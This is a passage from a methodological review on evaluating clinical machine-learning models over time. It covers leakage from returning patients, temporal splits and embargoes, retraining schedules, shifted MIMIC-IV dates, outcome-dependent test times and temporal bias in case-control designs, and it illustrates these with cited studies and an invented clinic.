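In that experiment, the training data could include a patient's later hours, which a hospital would not yet have. Hendel removed them in the next experiment. For each test patient, he set a cut at the middle of the sampled hours and tested only on hours from the cut onwards. An earlier hour could enter training only if its 12-hour horizon had ended by the cut, so that its label was already known. The advantage of having the patient in training disappeared. With values carried forward, the difference was −0.007 (range over repeated runs −0.014 to 0.001), compared with +0.151 for randomly chosen hours in the same group of patients. With raw values, the difference was also slightly negative.

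This result supports keeping returning patients in the test set, but only in a narrow case. All the earlier hours that qualified were negative, because the analysis excluded every hour from the onset of sepsis onwards, and only 805 of the 1,305 test patients had any such hours. The experiment therefore shows that knowing that a patient did not have sepsis earlier in the week does not help to predict it later. It does not cover diabetes or recurring infections, where the training data may contain the same patient with a positive label.

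Hendel could test a split by calendar date only on mortgages and hard drives, because the intensive care data record time since admission rather than dates. Even with this split, training on earlier records of the same loans or drives, instead of other ones, raised the AUROC on later records by 0.043 for loans and 0.041 for drives. An embargo between the two periods reduced both gains, and the remaining gain for drives could be due to chance.

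These figures probably overstate what a hospital would see. In the calendar experiment, every record of a drive that eventually failed counted as positive, however early it was. A drive that was still producing records after the cut had presumably not failed yet, so on the day of the cut nobody could have given its earlier records a positive label. The training labels therefore contained information from after the cut, which a model could use if it recognized the drive. In the invented clinic, B's June 2023 examination has the same problem, because the 12 months that decide its label run past the cut. Returning patients can stay in the test without this distortion only if every training label was known by the cut.

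As Little warned, a model can still use other shortcuts when it is tested on held-out patients. On held-out patients in the sepsis data, a model given only the number of hours the patient had been in intensive care reached an AUROC of 0.728. Adding the measurement counts raised it to 0.761, and adding the clinical values raised it only to 0.779. Most of the model's apparent ability to assess the patient's condition was therefore available from time in intensive care and how often staff took measurements. Hendel recommends reporting such a baseline next to the model's score, and it is still needed when the data are split by patient.

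### What exclusion costs

Jang and colleagues trained on blood smears from April 2024 to September 2025 and tested on smears from October to December 2025. So that no patient appeared in both sets, they dropped 692 later examinations from 337 returning patients and kept 1,614 examinations from 1,220 others. This excluded 22% of the later period's patients and 30% of its examinations. The excluded patients averaged about 2.1 examinations each in those three months, compared with about 1.3 for the others. Patients examined more often are probably sicker or being treated for a chronic illness.

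The AUROCs on the remaining patients ranged from 0.621 for diabetes to 0.883 for a raised level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. They are reasonable estimates for people who are new to the laboratory, but they don't cover three in ten of the smears it handled that quarter. Excluding returning patients is easy to defend for diabetes, because that label is stable. It is harder to defend for septic shock, which lasts days, so a patient's smear from the previous spring would reveal little about whether they have it now.

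Excluding returning patients from the later test set causes selection bias. The bias grows with the length of the training period, because more of the later patients have been seen before and the remaining ones are more unusual. In a screening programme with ten years of training data, the women with no earlier mammogram would mostly be those who had just reached the starting age or had recently moved to the area. Testing on them would provide little information about how well the model works for the women who make up most of the programme.

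In a small data set, excluding returning patients can leave no positive examinations in the test set. Of the invented clinic's four examinations in 2024, only B's is positive. Excluding the returning patients, B and C, leaves only D and E, both negative, so neither sensitivity nor AUROC can be calculated.

Deleting returning patients from the training data, as Avati and colleagues did, keeps the test population intact. Their test included 7,211 patients with hospital stays from 2017 onwards, and the best model reached an AUROC of 0.85. But the bias moves to the training data, which no longer include the patients who came back. The tested model also differs from the one a hospital would use, since a hospital has no reason to discard returning patients' records. In the invented clinic, only A's three examinations would be left for training.

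Excluding returning patients sometimes changes the result very little. In *Development and temporal validation of a calibrated machine learning model*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a model for patients in a Chinese hospital who had just had blood taken to look for bacteria. It estimated the probability that this or any later culture during the stay would be positive. They trained it on 32,491 admissions from 2022 and 2023. On all 11,898 admissions from January to early September 2024, its AUROC was 0.798 (95% confidence interval 0.784 to 0.813). On the 10,785 of these whose patients were not in the training data, it was 0.791 (0.775 to 0.806).

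A much larger difference appeared when Huang and colleagues looked at adults and children separately. The AUROC was 0.679 in adults and 0.663 in children, compared with 0.798 for everyone together. Cultures were positive in 14.3% of adult admissions and 2.0% of children's, so a rule based only on whether the patient was an adult reached 0.721. According to the published counts for patients of known age, about half of all possible pairs of a positive and a negative admission consist of an adult with a positive culture and a child with a negative one, and age alone ranks those pairs correctly. But a doctor with a feverish child wants to know which feverish children have bacteria in their blood, and the model is much worse at this than the overall AUROC suggests.

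Age is a genuine predictor here, unlike in Little's example, but the lesson for test sets is similar. Separating new from returning patients changed the AUROC by less than 0.01, while separating adults from children lowered it by more than 0.1. Children accounted for 65% of returning patients' admissions and 54% of new patients', so excluding either new or returning patients slightly changes the mix of ages, on which the AUROC depends.

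### Scoring new and returning patients separately

A hospital can score every examination from the later period and report separate results for all patients, new patients and returning patients. The result for all patients estimates how the model would have performed if the hospital had started using it at the beginning of that period. The result for new patients is a better guide for other hospitals, although it still reflects the first hospital's equipment and practices.

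Returning patients need their own score because the other two scores do not show how well the model ranks them. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one positive and one negative admission, that the model orders correctly. In the blood culture data, only 74 of the 894 positive admissions and 1,039 of the 11,004 negative ones came from returning patients. Both patients are new in 83% of pairs, one is returning in 16%, and both are returning in less than 1%. The model could therefore rank returning patients very poorly against each other with little effect on the overall AUROC.

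The published figures imply that the model correctly ordered roughly 83% of the pairs with at least one returning patient, compared with 79.1% of the new-patient pairs and 79.8% of all pairs. The somewhat better result may be due to recognition or to the larger share of children, but with 74 positive admissions it may also be chance.

In one study that reported results for both groups, a model performed no better on returning patients than on new ones. For *External Validation and Updating of a Statistical Civilian-Based Suicide Risk Model*, researchers trained the model on earlier visits to US Navy primary care clinics and tested it on later ones. The AUROC was 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.77) for service members who were also in the training data and 0.75 (0.72 to 0.78) for those who were not.

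A difference between the scores for returning and new patients is ambiguous. The model may score higher on returning patients because it has learned about them or because their cases are easier to judge. If their cases are harder, the two effects can cancel out. Training two versions of the model separates these effects. One is trained on data that includes the returning patients' earlier examinations, and the other has the same number of examinations from other people instead. Both versions then score the same later examinations of the returning patients, as in Hendel's experiments. Any difference must come from having those patients in the training data. A hospital that will keep training on its own patients can fairly count any gain if all the training labels were final by the cutoff date, but a company that sells the model to other hospitals cannot, and it should lead with the score on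 new patients.

A model tested on returning patients should also be compared with repeating each patient's earlier result, which the doctor already has. Without that comparison, high accuracy can look more impressive than it is. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* gives an extreme case. Physicians in a surgical intensive care unit filled in a daily questionnaire about infection and organ failure, and the task was to predict the next day's answers. No patient was in both the training and the test data. Repeating the previous day's answers was right 96.19% of the time, while a trained model that also had a day of physiological measurements was right 96.09% of the time. The answers may have been stable partly because the form showed physicians what they had entered before.

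## Where should the cut in time fall, and what does a temporal split reveal?

A patient-level split draws its training and test patients from the same years. If the hospital replaced its scanners halfway through those years, the model is trained and tested on the same mixture of images from the old and new machines. The score therefore can't show how a model already in use would have performed when the new machines arrived. A temporal split can show this if the cut falls before the replacement.

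*Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) groups such changes by where they arise. Patient populations change when a new disease appears or other clinics refer different people. Practice changes with new guidelines, drugs, tests and payment rules. Records change when a hospital buys new software or adopts another coding system.

Guo and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that had tried to keep a clinical model working through such changes. All 11 studies that measured calibration found that it got worse over time. Of the 12 that measured how well the model ranked patients, usually with the AUROC, only three found a decline, and all three used data from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Researchers who saw no decline had less reason to publish a remedy, so decline is probably less common in general than it was in these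 studies.

A model loses calibration more easily than the ability to rank patients. If an infection becomes twice as common in every group of patients, the AUROC hardly changes, but the model's probabilities are about half what they should be. A temporal test that measures only the AUROC can miss this miscalibration. Eight of the 15 studies reported a change in the outcome rate.

### One cut or many

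The result of a single cut can depend heavily on its date. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) introduces EMDOT, a framework that repeats the test at many cuts. The idea comes from finance, where investors test trading rules on past prices. At each simulated deployment date, EMDOT trains a model on the data up to that date and scores it separately on every later year or month. With ten years of data, yearly cuts and at least four years for training, this gives seven models and 21 scores on later years.

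Zhou and colleagues applied EMDOT to cancer registries, two sets of COVID-19 records, intensive care stays, a liver transplant waiting list and chest X-rays. Each patient appears only once in all except the X-rays. Any gap between a random and a temporal split in those datasets must therefore come from time, because no patient can be in both the training and test data. The AUROC from the random split was mostly higher than that of any model a hospital could have had at the time.

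The lung cancer data show why the choice of date matters. The task was to predict whether a patient would be alive five years after diagnosis, using US registry data that begin in 1975. The AUROC jumped in 1983, when the registry introduced a four-digit code for how far the tumour had spread, and jumped again when a ten-digit code replaced it by 1988. The registry dropped the ten-digit code in 2003, and several models that had relied on it became much worse. A developer who cut the data in the mid-1990s and tested up to 2002 would have reported a stable model, but a few more years of test data would have shown a large fall in performance.

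Testing models from several cuts in time also helps to find why performance falls. If all the models get worse in the same calendar year, something probably happened in that year, such as a change of codes. If each model gets worse at about the same time after its own cut, gradual change is more likely. Averaging the results over all the cuts would hide this difference.

The EMDOT results also show that the best model on a random split can fall behind as it ages. With a random split, a neural network had the best AUROC for breast, colon and lung cancer, but it led logistic regression by less than 0.01. Logistic regression overtook it once the models were 30, 5 and 4 years old respectively. Training on all past data was usually safer than training on the latest four years or months. For lung cancer, by the early 1990s the latest four years of data included only patients with ten-digit codes,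 while a model trained on the full history had also learned to predict without them. The national COVID-19 data were an exception. Training on recent months worked better there because, with 941,140 patients and few inputs, the older months were unnecessary.

*Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong's public hospitals, trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on 2018 data, so that differences in difficulty between test years could not affect the comparison. The AUROC for death was 0.852 for the model trained on 2008 data, 0.881 for 2013 and 0.878 for 2017. The model trained on ten-year-old data was therefore less than 0.03 below the other two, and the 2017 model did slightly worse than the 2013 model.

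Temporal splits were rare when EMDOT appeared. Zhou and colleagues checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that 21 ignored time when splitting their data, while the other two were unclear.

### Testing a model that the hospital retrains

A hospital that plans to retrain its model regularly needs to test the whole retraining schedule. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, did this with 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. When a child arrived, the model estimated whether they would need a hospital bed. The researchers used the first year only for training and tuning, then simulated the model's use over the next five years, comparing retraining intervals from one week to three years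 with no retraining at all.

Besides the AUROC, they measured a daily bed error. For each day, they added up the patients' predicted probabilities of admission and took the absolute difference between that sum and the number of children admitted. They then averaged these differences over the days.

| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
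| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave the same AUROC as retraining every week, but more than twice the bed error. The model that was never retrained did worst, with its AUROC falling from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024 and its bed error rising from 2.7 to 10.6, more than a quarter of the roughly 38 daily admissions. Most of the change in the data came from January 2022 onwards, around the time of Western Australia's largest wave of COVID-19, so a test period that ended in 2021 would have missed most of the problem. The hospital also saw about a third more patients a day in August than in January, so seasonal variation could look like a trend in a test of only a few months.

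*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a similar emergency model on data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it unchanged from 2018 to 2023. The model's mean AUROC over those six years was 0.875, slightly above the 0.860 on the training data, but its bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. The 0.04 was measured on the training data, so the error would have risen somewhat on any new patients, even without drift.

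The same caution applies to a model that predicts severe thirst after surgery. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports an AUROC of 0.881 on 152 later patients, but a calibration slope of only 0.58. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower one means the probabilities are too extreme, a typical sign of overfitting. The later patients hardly differed from the earlier ones in their inputs or their rate of thirst, so the same fault would probably have appeared in new patients from the original period. To isolate the effect of time, developers can hold out some patients from just before the cut, as EMDOT does, and compare the model's score on them with its score on later patients.

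### Labels that cross the cut

In Perth the label arrives within hours, so a model retrained on Monday can use nearly all examinations up to Sunday. This is impossible with a 12-month prediction horizon. Of the six examinations before the invented clinic's cut on 1 January 2024, four have a known label on that day, including A's from June 2023, which is positive. B's and C's examinations from the same month do not. The developers can handle these missing labels in three ways.

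| Training data | Examinations | Positive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only labels known on 1 January 2024 | 4 | 1 | Recent negatives are missing |
| All six, with labels learned later | 6 | 1 | Nobody could have built the model on that date |
| Embargo on all of 2023 | 3 | 0 | A's positive examination is lost |

Keeping only the known labels biases the training data. An examination from the year before the cut can already have a positive label but not a negative one, because a negative label requires 12 months without a diagnosis. Of the three June 2023 examinations, only A's positive one is left, although the other two turn out negative. Suppose a larger clinic has 1,000 examinations a year, 10% of them positive, with the diagnoses spread evenly over the following 12 months. With two years of data, it has all the labels from the first year and about 50 from the second, all of them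 positive. The positive share in training rises from 10% to 150 out of 1,050, or 14%, so the model will overestimate risk. The problem is worse if the clinic bought a new scanner in the second year, because all the labelled images from that scanner are positive and the model can treat the scanner itself as a sign of disease.

Counting everyone without a diagnosis as negative creates the opposite error. This happens to be right for B and C, but would be wrong for a patient who visited in June 2023 and received the diagnosis in February 2024.

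Waiting for the true labels avoids both distortions and keeps every examination, but the model then depends on events up to June 2024, in the middle of the test period. It is tested as if it were available in January, although it could not have been built until summer. Late labels can also leak the answer for a returning patient, as they probably did in Hendel's records of hard drives. If someone examined in December 2023 and again in March 2024 is diagnosed in October 2024, that diagnosis makes both examinations positive.

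An embargo removes all examinations in the last 12 months before the cut from training, whatever their labels. Every remaining label was final on 1 January 2024, and positives and negatives have had the same time to appear. The developers lose a year of data, and the newest training examination is a year old when testing starts. That delay is realistic, because a model trained on fully observed 12-month labels always lags by a year. But in the invented clinic only three negative examinations remain, too few to train a model. The developers could instead keep all six examinations and start testing in January 2025, but then only D's examination of June 2025 has a label. In a small data set, the only solution may be a shorter prediction horizon.

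*MarathonTS* (2026), a benchmark for non-medical time series, sets the embargo to match both the longest prediction horizon and the longest stretch of past data that the model takes as input, which are each 168 hours. The horizon matters more for a clinic that will keep seeing its patients, because a model that reads the last six months of a patient's history on 2 January 2024 will use data from 2023, as a doctor would. An embargo as long as the horizon removes half a day of data for 12-hour sepsis prediction and five years for five-year survival prediction.

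EMDOT did not apply such a gap to the cancer data. In its simulation, a model deployed in 2000 trains on patients diagnosed up to 2000, whose five-year survival nobody could know before 2005. The cancer models are therefore about five years older than their stated age, and performance in a hospital would probably start lower before declining. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) handled the problem better in a study of homelessness services, which used 18 successive cuts. For the cut on 1 January 2019, the latest 12-month label period started on 1 January 2018 and ended at the cut. To recover training data, the study added earlier 12-month periods, moving back three months at a time to 2013.

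An embargo does not stop a model from recognizing returning patients. In Hendel's calendar experiments, having the same loans in both the training and test data still raised the AUROC by 0.032 (range 0.003 to 0.065) with an embargo. For ship records, the gain was about 0.014 with or without an embargo, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Which date decides the side of the cut

An examination on a single day has one obvious date, but a hospital stay has both an admission and a discharge date, and the choice between them can change who is in the test set. Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), in *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning*, faced a similar choice between the start and completion dates of 42,112 clinical trials. Their model predicts, before a trial starts, whether it will have an unusually high rate of dosing errors. They first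 planned to sort the trials by start date and test on the latest ones. But the data included only trials that had ended, so a recently started trial could appear only if it was short. The later periods would have contained too many short trials, which also tend to be small. Sorting by completion date made the training and test trials more similar in size.

The same bias appears when a hospital exports only completed stays. Of the patients admitted in the week before the export, the file includes only those who went home quickly.

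Sorting by completion date has its own drawback, because the model makes its prediction when a trial starts. A test trial that ran for ten years may have begun long before many of the training trials, so the model may learn from trials that nobody had yet conceived when it would have had to make that prediction. A cleaner solution for hospital stays is to sort by index time and leave a gap, both before the cut and at the end of the data, that is long enough for nearly all stays to finish. For trials that last years, that gap would use up much of the data, so the compromise by Hêche and colleagues is understandable.

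Patients can also be sorted by the date of their first visit. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* ordered 373,890 patients this way and used the latest 7% as its general test set. These patients were all fairly new to the hospital, so none could have as long a history as the earliest patients.

### Public data with shifted dates

Many researchers cannot make an exact cut because the public data do not include the real dates. To protect patients in *MIMIC-IV*, a widely used collection of emergency and intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) shifted each patient's dates by a random amount into the years 2100 to 2200. All of one patient's dates move together, so the time between their admissions remains correct, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have come years apart.

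The real date is known only to within a three-year range. Each patient has an *anchor year*, which is a shifted year, and a group, such as 2011–2013, that contains the corresponding real year. If the anchor year is 2158 and the group is 2011–2013, an admission in 2158 took place between 2011 and 2013. An admission in 2160 came two calendar years later, between 2013 and 2015.

A cut on 1 January 2014, between two groups, therefore sorts admissions in the anchor year exactly. The patient's "2160" admission could fall on either side. Most of the uncertain admissions belong to returning patients, and dropping them all would exclude many of these patients, whom the test may need.

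Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology*, tested their model on MIMIC-IV and on a group of London hospitals. The London data had real dates, and they cut it at 1 January 2024. They cut MIMIC-IV at 1 January 2019, which falls inside the 2017–2019 date group, so many admissions could belong to either side. They also describe the anchor year as the real year of admission, which contradicts the documentation by Johnson and colleagues. Taken literally, their method would not put the admissions in chronological order. They warn that one MIMIC-IV result, the share of truly suitable patients among the model's top five each day, needs more caution because the dates are approximate.

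Zhou and colleagues used the middle of each date range, which placed many stays in 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018. The performance of their intensive care and X-ray models hardly declined over time, but they note that the uncertain dates may have smoothed out real changes.

### Is a later period an external test?

Researchers disagree about whether a temporal split at the same hospital counts as external validation. *Validation is not enough* lists internal, temporal and external validation as three separate kinds, while *Progress in sepsis prediction models* calls "temporal external validation" one of the gold standards.

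In *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging*, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2024) reviewed models that look for abnormalities in routine brain scans. They excluded 218 studies that had tested only on held-out data from the same source, but accepted a test on data from a later period. Of the 16 included studies, nine had tested at other institutions and seven only on later data. The reviewers rated all seven at high risk of bias in patient selection, because a test on later data gives little evidence of whether a model works elsewhere.

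This rating is right for a product that a company wants to sell to many hospitals. A later period at one hospital usually has the same referral area and many of the same staff and machines, so it cannot show how the model performs where these differ. The rating is too harsh for a hospital that built a model for its own patients, since a later period is the closest retrospective match to the intended use. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), a letter in *Nature Medicine*, goes further and argues for recurring tests on each hospital's own data instead of external validation.

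A test at another hospital often uses data from other years too, which makes the effects of place and time hard to separate. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) separated them by training models on data from one US health system, MGB, and testing them on data from another, Duke. The baseline was performance on Duke data from the same calendar year, and the researchers measured how much performance fell as the gap in years grew. With a two-year gap, a model trained on a single year's data lost 11.5%, and one that used a transfer-learning method, TransGLM, lost 5.67%.

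## Which of a patient's examinations should be tested?

After splitting the data, developers must choose which of each patient's examinations to score. They can take the first, the last, one at random or all of them. They can also choose based on the outcome, for example by taking the last examination before each diagnosis. The table applies these rules to all five patients of the invented clinic, using the 12-month horizon.

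| Rule | Positive | Negative | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First examination | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Last examination in the records | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| One labelled examination at random (average) | 1.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| All examinations | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Last before the diagnosis or, for patients without one, last with a known label | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Testing only each patient's first examination suits a model that a clinic runs once, when a patient joins. This doesn't measure how the model performs at later visits, and here it leaves no positive examinations in the test set.

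The last examination is a poor choice because nobody at a visit knows that it will be the patient's last. In these records, a series ends because the patient received the diagnosis or because the data stop. Choosing the last examination therefore gives three positives and two examinations without a label.

Choosing one examination per patient at random counts every patient once. But a diagnosis ends the series of visits, so patients who fall ill early have fewer examinations, and their positive one is more likely to be chosen. D's positive examination has a one-in-two chance and A's a one-in-three chance, although each occurred once in the clinic.

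Testing a model on all labelled examinations matches how it would be used in a clinic that runs it at every visit. Patients with more labelled examinations then have more influence on the score, and developers have to account for this when they calculate the score and its uncertainty.

### Why the last examination before a diagnosis misleads

Under the last rule in the table, the positives are A's examination of June 2023, B's of June 2024 and D's of June 2025, taken five, nine and three months before diagnosis. The negatives are C's and E's examinations of June 2024. The rule drops six labelled examinations, five of them from patients who were later diagnosed. These include D's examination of June 2024, 15 months before diagnosis, and A's of June 2022, 17 months before. Both are labelled negative, but the disease may already have begun, so they are among the negatives a model is most likely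 to misclassify.

Suppose the model gives both of these examinations a higher risk than B's positive one, and otherwise ranks every positive above every negative. Its AUROC is then 1 on the five selected examinations. All 11 labelled examinations form 24 positive-negative pairs, and the model ranks two of them wrongly, so its AUROC on the full set is 0.92. The selection also raises the share of positives from 27% to 60%, which makes the positive predictive value look better.

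The clinic can't select examinations this way, because when A comes in June 2022, the doctor doesn't know how far off a diagnosis is. No ward could use a sepsis model timed from onset, for the same reason.

### Counting back from death or from a blood test

Sherman, Gurm and colleagues (2018), in *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction*, measured the effect using intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess. One task was to predict death in hospital, using 49,909 adult admissions, 5,244 of which ended in death. The other was to predict whether a patient's blood potassium would be low within the next 12 hours. They split the admissions at random 100 times, using three-quarters for training each time, and fitted a simple linear model to summaries of the preceding 12 hours.

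In the outcome-dependent version, the model predicted death from data available 24 hours before the patient died or went home. It had an AUROC of 0.963 when tested in the same way. For potassium, the prediction time was 12 hours before each blood test, and the AUROC was 0.897. The death task is easy in this form because a patient about to go home usually looks well, while one about to die usually looks very ill.

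Sherman and colleagues then tested models repeatedly during the stay, at times measured from admission, as a ward would run them. The table shows the AUROC on these tests.

| Task | Trained at outcome-dependent times | Trained at times counted from admission |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Low potassium | 0.740 | 0.829 |

Counting back from the outcome therefore made the test too easy. It also produced a worse model, probably because the training data lacked the ambiguous hours in the middle of a stay.

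The size of the potassium gap is less certain than it appears in the table. Many 12-hour periods contained no potassium test, so the researchers labelled them with the patient's most recent earlier result, which the model may already have had among its inputs. This would favour the model trained on the same kind of label, and part of its lead of 0.089 may therefore come from the labelling.

The same experiments show why one early examination can't replace the rest. A model trained only on data from 12 hours after admission scored 0.821 when tested throughout the stay, compared with 0.882 for the model trained on predictions throughout the stay.

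### The score can also fall

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) found that a model's measured performance depended on which predictions they scored. They took a neural network trained on US intensive care data to predict sepsis within six hours and tested it, unchanged, on 40,132 admissions in Berlin. The AUROC was 0.67 when they scored every hour and 0.61 when they scored one prediction per patient, six hours before onset.

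The difference probably comes from which hours count as positive. The hourly test counts all six hours before onset, including the last ones, when sepsis is easier to see. The single prediction uses only the earliest hour, which is the hardest. The network had also learned to make hourly predictions. Lauritsen and colleagues found a much higher score at a fixed time before onset, but they trained and tested their models on the same outcome-dependent data.

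Patients without sepsis have no onset to count back from, so researchers have to choose a reference time for them. Do and colleagues paired each of these patients with a sepsis patient and used the hour of the stay at which that patient's sepsis began. Studies without such matching often count back from the end of the stay, and patients who are about to leave are easy to classify as negative.

A third method takes each patient's highest prediction before onset. Longer stays tend to get higher scores by chance alone, because the maximum of many predictions is usually larger than the maximum of a few. Sherman and colleagues calculated their AUROC for repeated predictions of death in essentially this way, so length of stay may also have influenced their figures of 0.882 and 0.831.

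Sepsis studies have often used times that depend on the outcome. Of the 19 earlier studies that Lauritsen and colleagues classified, nine used a fixed time before onset. In their own comparison, this version had the best calibration of the four, so checking calibration on the same test data would not have exposed the problem.

### Temporal bias in case-control studies

In a *case-control study*, researchers compare the earlier records of people who have a disease (the cases) and people who don't (the controls). This is efficient when the disease is rare, because researchers don't have to follow thousands of healthy people to find a few cases. But they usually date the cases' records relative to the diagnosis.

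Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal bias in case-control design*, describe becoming ill as a process that takes months or years. If a study examines cases only shortly before diagnosis, it captures only the end of that process, when cases differ most from controls. The paper calls the resulting error *temporal bias*. For example, the first study of Lyme disease included only patients who already had arthritis. It linked the arthritis to an earlier ring-shaped rash but missed the tick bite that came before the rash. A doctor who relied on that study would not have worried about a patient with a fresh bite.

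The main experiment used insurance claims to predict childbirth, because it is well known when the signs of pregnancy appear. The data covered 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December 2015 and 30,000 who did not give birth that year, matched on age and area. Some models learned from one month of records, three months before the birth, and others learned from the records of January 2015, whenever the birth took place.

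The models trained and tested on records from three months before birth did best. When Yuan and colleagues tested the same models on the January records, they did much worse, mainly because they missed births. Many women who gave birth in October, November or December were not yet pregnant in January, or only just pregnant, and the models classified them as controls with high confidence. Models trained and tested on January records scored in between. Every version used data from the same women, so the difference came from the timing and not from the share of births.

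A recurrent neural network, a more powerful algorithm, outperformed logistic regression on the unrealistic test but did worse on the January records. As with record-level splits, a developer who relied on the unrealistic test would have picked the wrong model.

Temporal bias can also exaggerate the association between a single risk factor and a disease. One analysis linked heart attacks to lipoprotein(a), a protein in the blood, using hospital samples taken from cases at the time of the heart attack. Those samples cannot show whether the level had been high for years or had just risen. Yuan and colleagues simulated the missing earlier measurements. If the level had risen gradually, the association at a random earlier time would have been only 17% to 64% as large as the reported one. If it had jumped at the start of the simulated period, the association would have been almost unchanged. The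 range depends on assumed paths, so it shows only how much the timing could have mattered.

The length of the period examined can also affect a study's result. A Spanish study had found fewer heart attacks among people who consumed the most olive oil over the past year, but an Italian study of the past two years had not. Yuan and colleagues simulated such studies with the records of almost 100,000 nurses. The simulated studies reproduced the protective effect when they covered one year, but only 41% found a significant effect when they covered two.

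### When the two designs agree

The usual alternative is a *cohort design*, in which researchers first define a group of patients and an index time, then follow everyone to see who develops the disease. In *Design matters in patient-level prediction*, Reps, Ryan and colleagues (2021) used US insurance claims to rebuild two published case-control models, one for dementia and one for type 2 diabetes, and to train a cohort model for each disease. They then tested all four models on data from a later period, predicting three-year risk at each patient's first eligible visit. The dementia test covered 12.3 million patients and the diabetes test 8.9 million.

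| Model | AUROC, own test data | AUROC, later visits | Mean predicted risk | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, case-control | 0.657 | 0.560 | 23.95% | 0.84% |
| Dementia, cohort | 0.944 | 0.897 | 0.70% | 0.84% |
| Diabetes, case-control | 0.833 | 0.733 | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes, cohort | 0.742 | 0.727 | 1.6% | 2.8% |

For diabetes, the two designs ranked later patients equally well. The case-control model looked much better on its own test data, by 0.091, but not on realistic visits. Its training data ran up to the day before the diagnosis, and one of its predictors was sugar in the urine, which may be a symptom of diabetes the patient already has. The case-control design therefore gave a usable ranking, but its own test data overstated its performance.

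For dementia, the gap is very large, mainly for reasons other than temporal bias. The researchers had matched each case with controls of the same age and sex, as the original study did, so the case-control model could not learn that dementia becomes more common with age. Within five-year age groups from age 65 upwards, the cohort model's advantage was less than 0.03. The models also used records from different periods, the case-control model from two to three years before the index time and the cohort model from the most recent year.

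Both case-control models greatly overestimated risk, because cases made up about 24% of the dementia training data and 9% of the diabetes training data. Reps and colleagues caution that two published models may not represent the tasks for which the case-control design is most harmful.

Researchers still choose index times by counting back from the diagnosis. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection*, Park, Pang and colleagues (2025) predicted cancers from conditions recorded at least 12 months before the diagnosis. Pancreatic cancer was 15.3 times as common among the 1% of people with the highest predicted risk as in the whole group, compared with 4.7 times as common among carriers of certain inherited mutations, who also made up about 1% of people.

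This comparison may favour the model. Yuan and colleagues point out that temporal bias cannot affect features that never change, such as genes, whereas medical records change as a cancer approaches. The 12-month gap removes the most revealing months, and moving the prediction back to three years before diagnosis lowered the model's AUROC for pancreatic cancer only from 0.697 to 0.655. The bias may therefore be moderate, but a screening programme would need to know how the model performs for everyone on a given date, however far they are from a diagnosis.

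### Requiring a long history

Some developers select patients by how many examinations they have had, often because the model takes several as input. In *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms*, Rakez, Louis and colleagues (2025) trained a network that combines a woman's current mammogram with up to four earlier ones. For this part of the study, they kept only women with at least five screening visits. This and some smaller exclusions cut the data from 131,297 women to 26,760.

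The rule leaves out women who have recently started screening, recently moved to the area or come irregularly. It also leaves out anyone whose cancer was found before her fifth visit. The median age rose from 55 to 60, and the share of women from one of the two screening centres fell from 39% to 14%.

This selection could raise or lower the score. In the full data, the median age was 61 for women with cancer and 55 for the others, but among women with five visits the medians were 63 and 60. Age therefore separates the two groups less well, which should make the task harder. The selection also excludes cancers found at a first screening, which are probably easier to see because they may have been growing for years. But women who attend regularly, mostly at one centre, are a more uniform group, which could make the task easier.

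With only the current mammogram, the AUROC was 0.742 (95% confidence interval 0.711 to 0.773) in the test on all women and 0.767 (0.702 to 0.829) in the test on women with five visits. The intervals overlap widely, and the model tested on women with five visits had extra training, so it is unclear from these figures whether restricting the test to those women raises or lowers the AUROC.

The definition of the "current" visit is a larger concern. For a woman with cancer, it was the examination that showed the suspicious lesion and led to the biopsy. For a woman without cancer, it was the last negative examination confirmed by a later negative visit. The score of 0.767 therefore mostly measures how well the model detects a visible cancer, not how well it predicts a future one. Because control examinations had to be negative, the rule may also exclude hard negatives, such as suspicious mammograms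 that turned out to be harmless, which would raise the score.

When Rakez and colleagues removed the current mammogram and used only the earlier, negative ones, the AUROC fell to between 0.644 and 0.674. This is closer to real prediction, but the choice of examinations still depends on the outcome. Every woman with cancer enters the test at the visit just before detection, and her examinations from two or three years earlier never count as separate negatives, just as the invented test dropped A's visit of June 2022.

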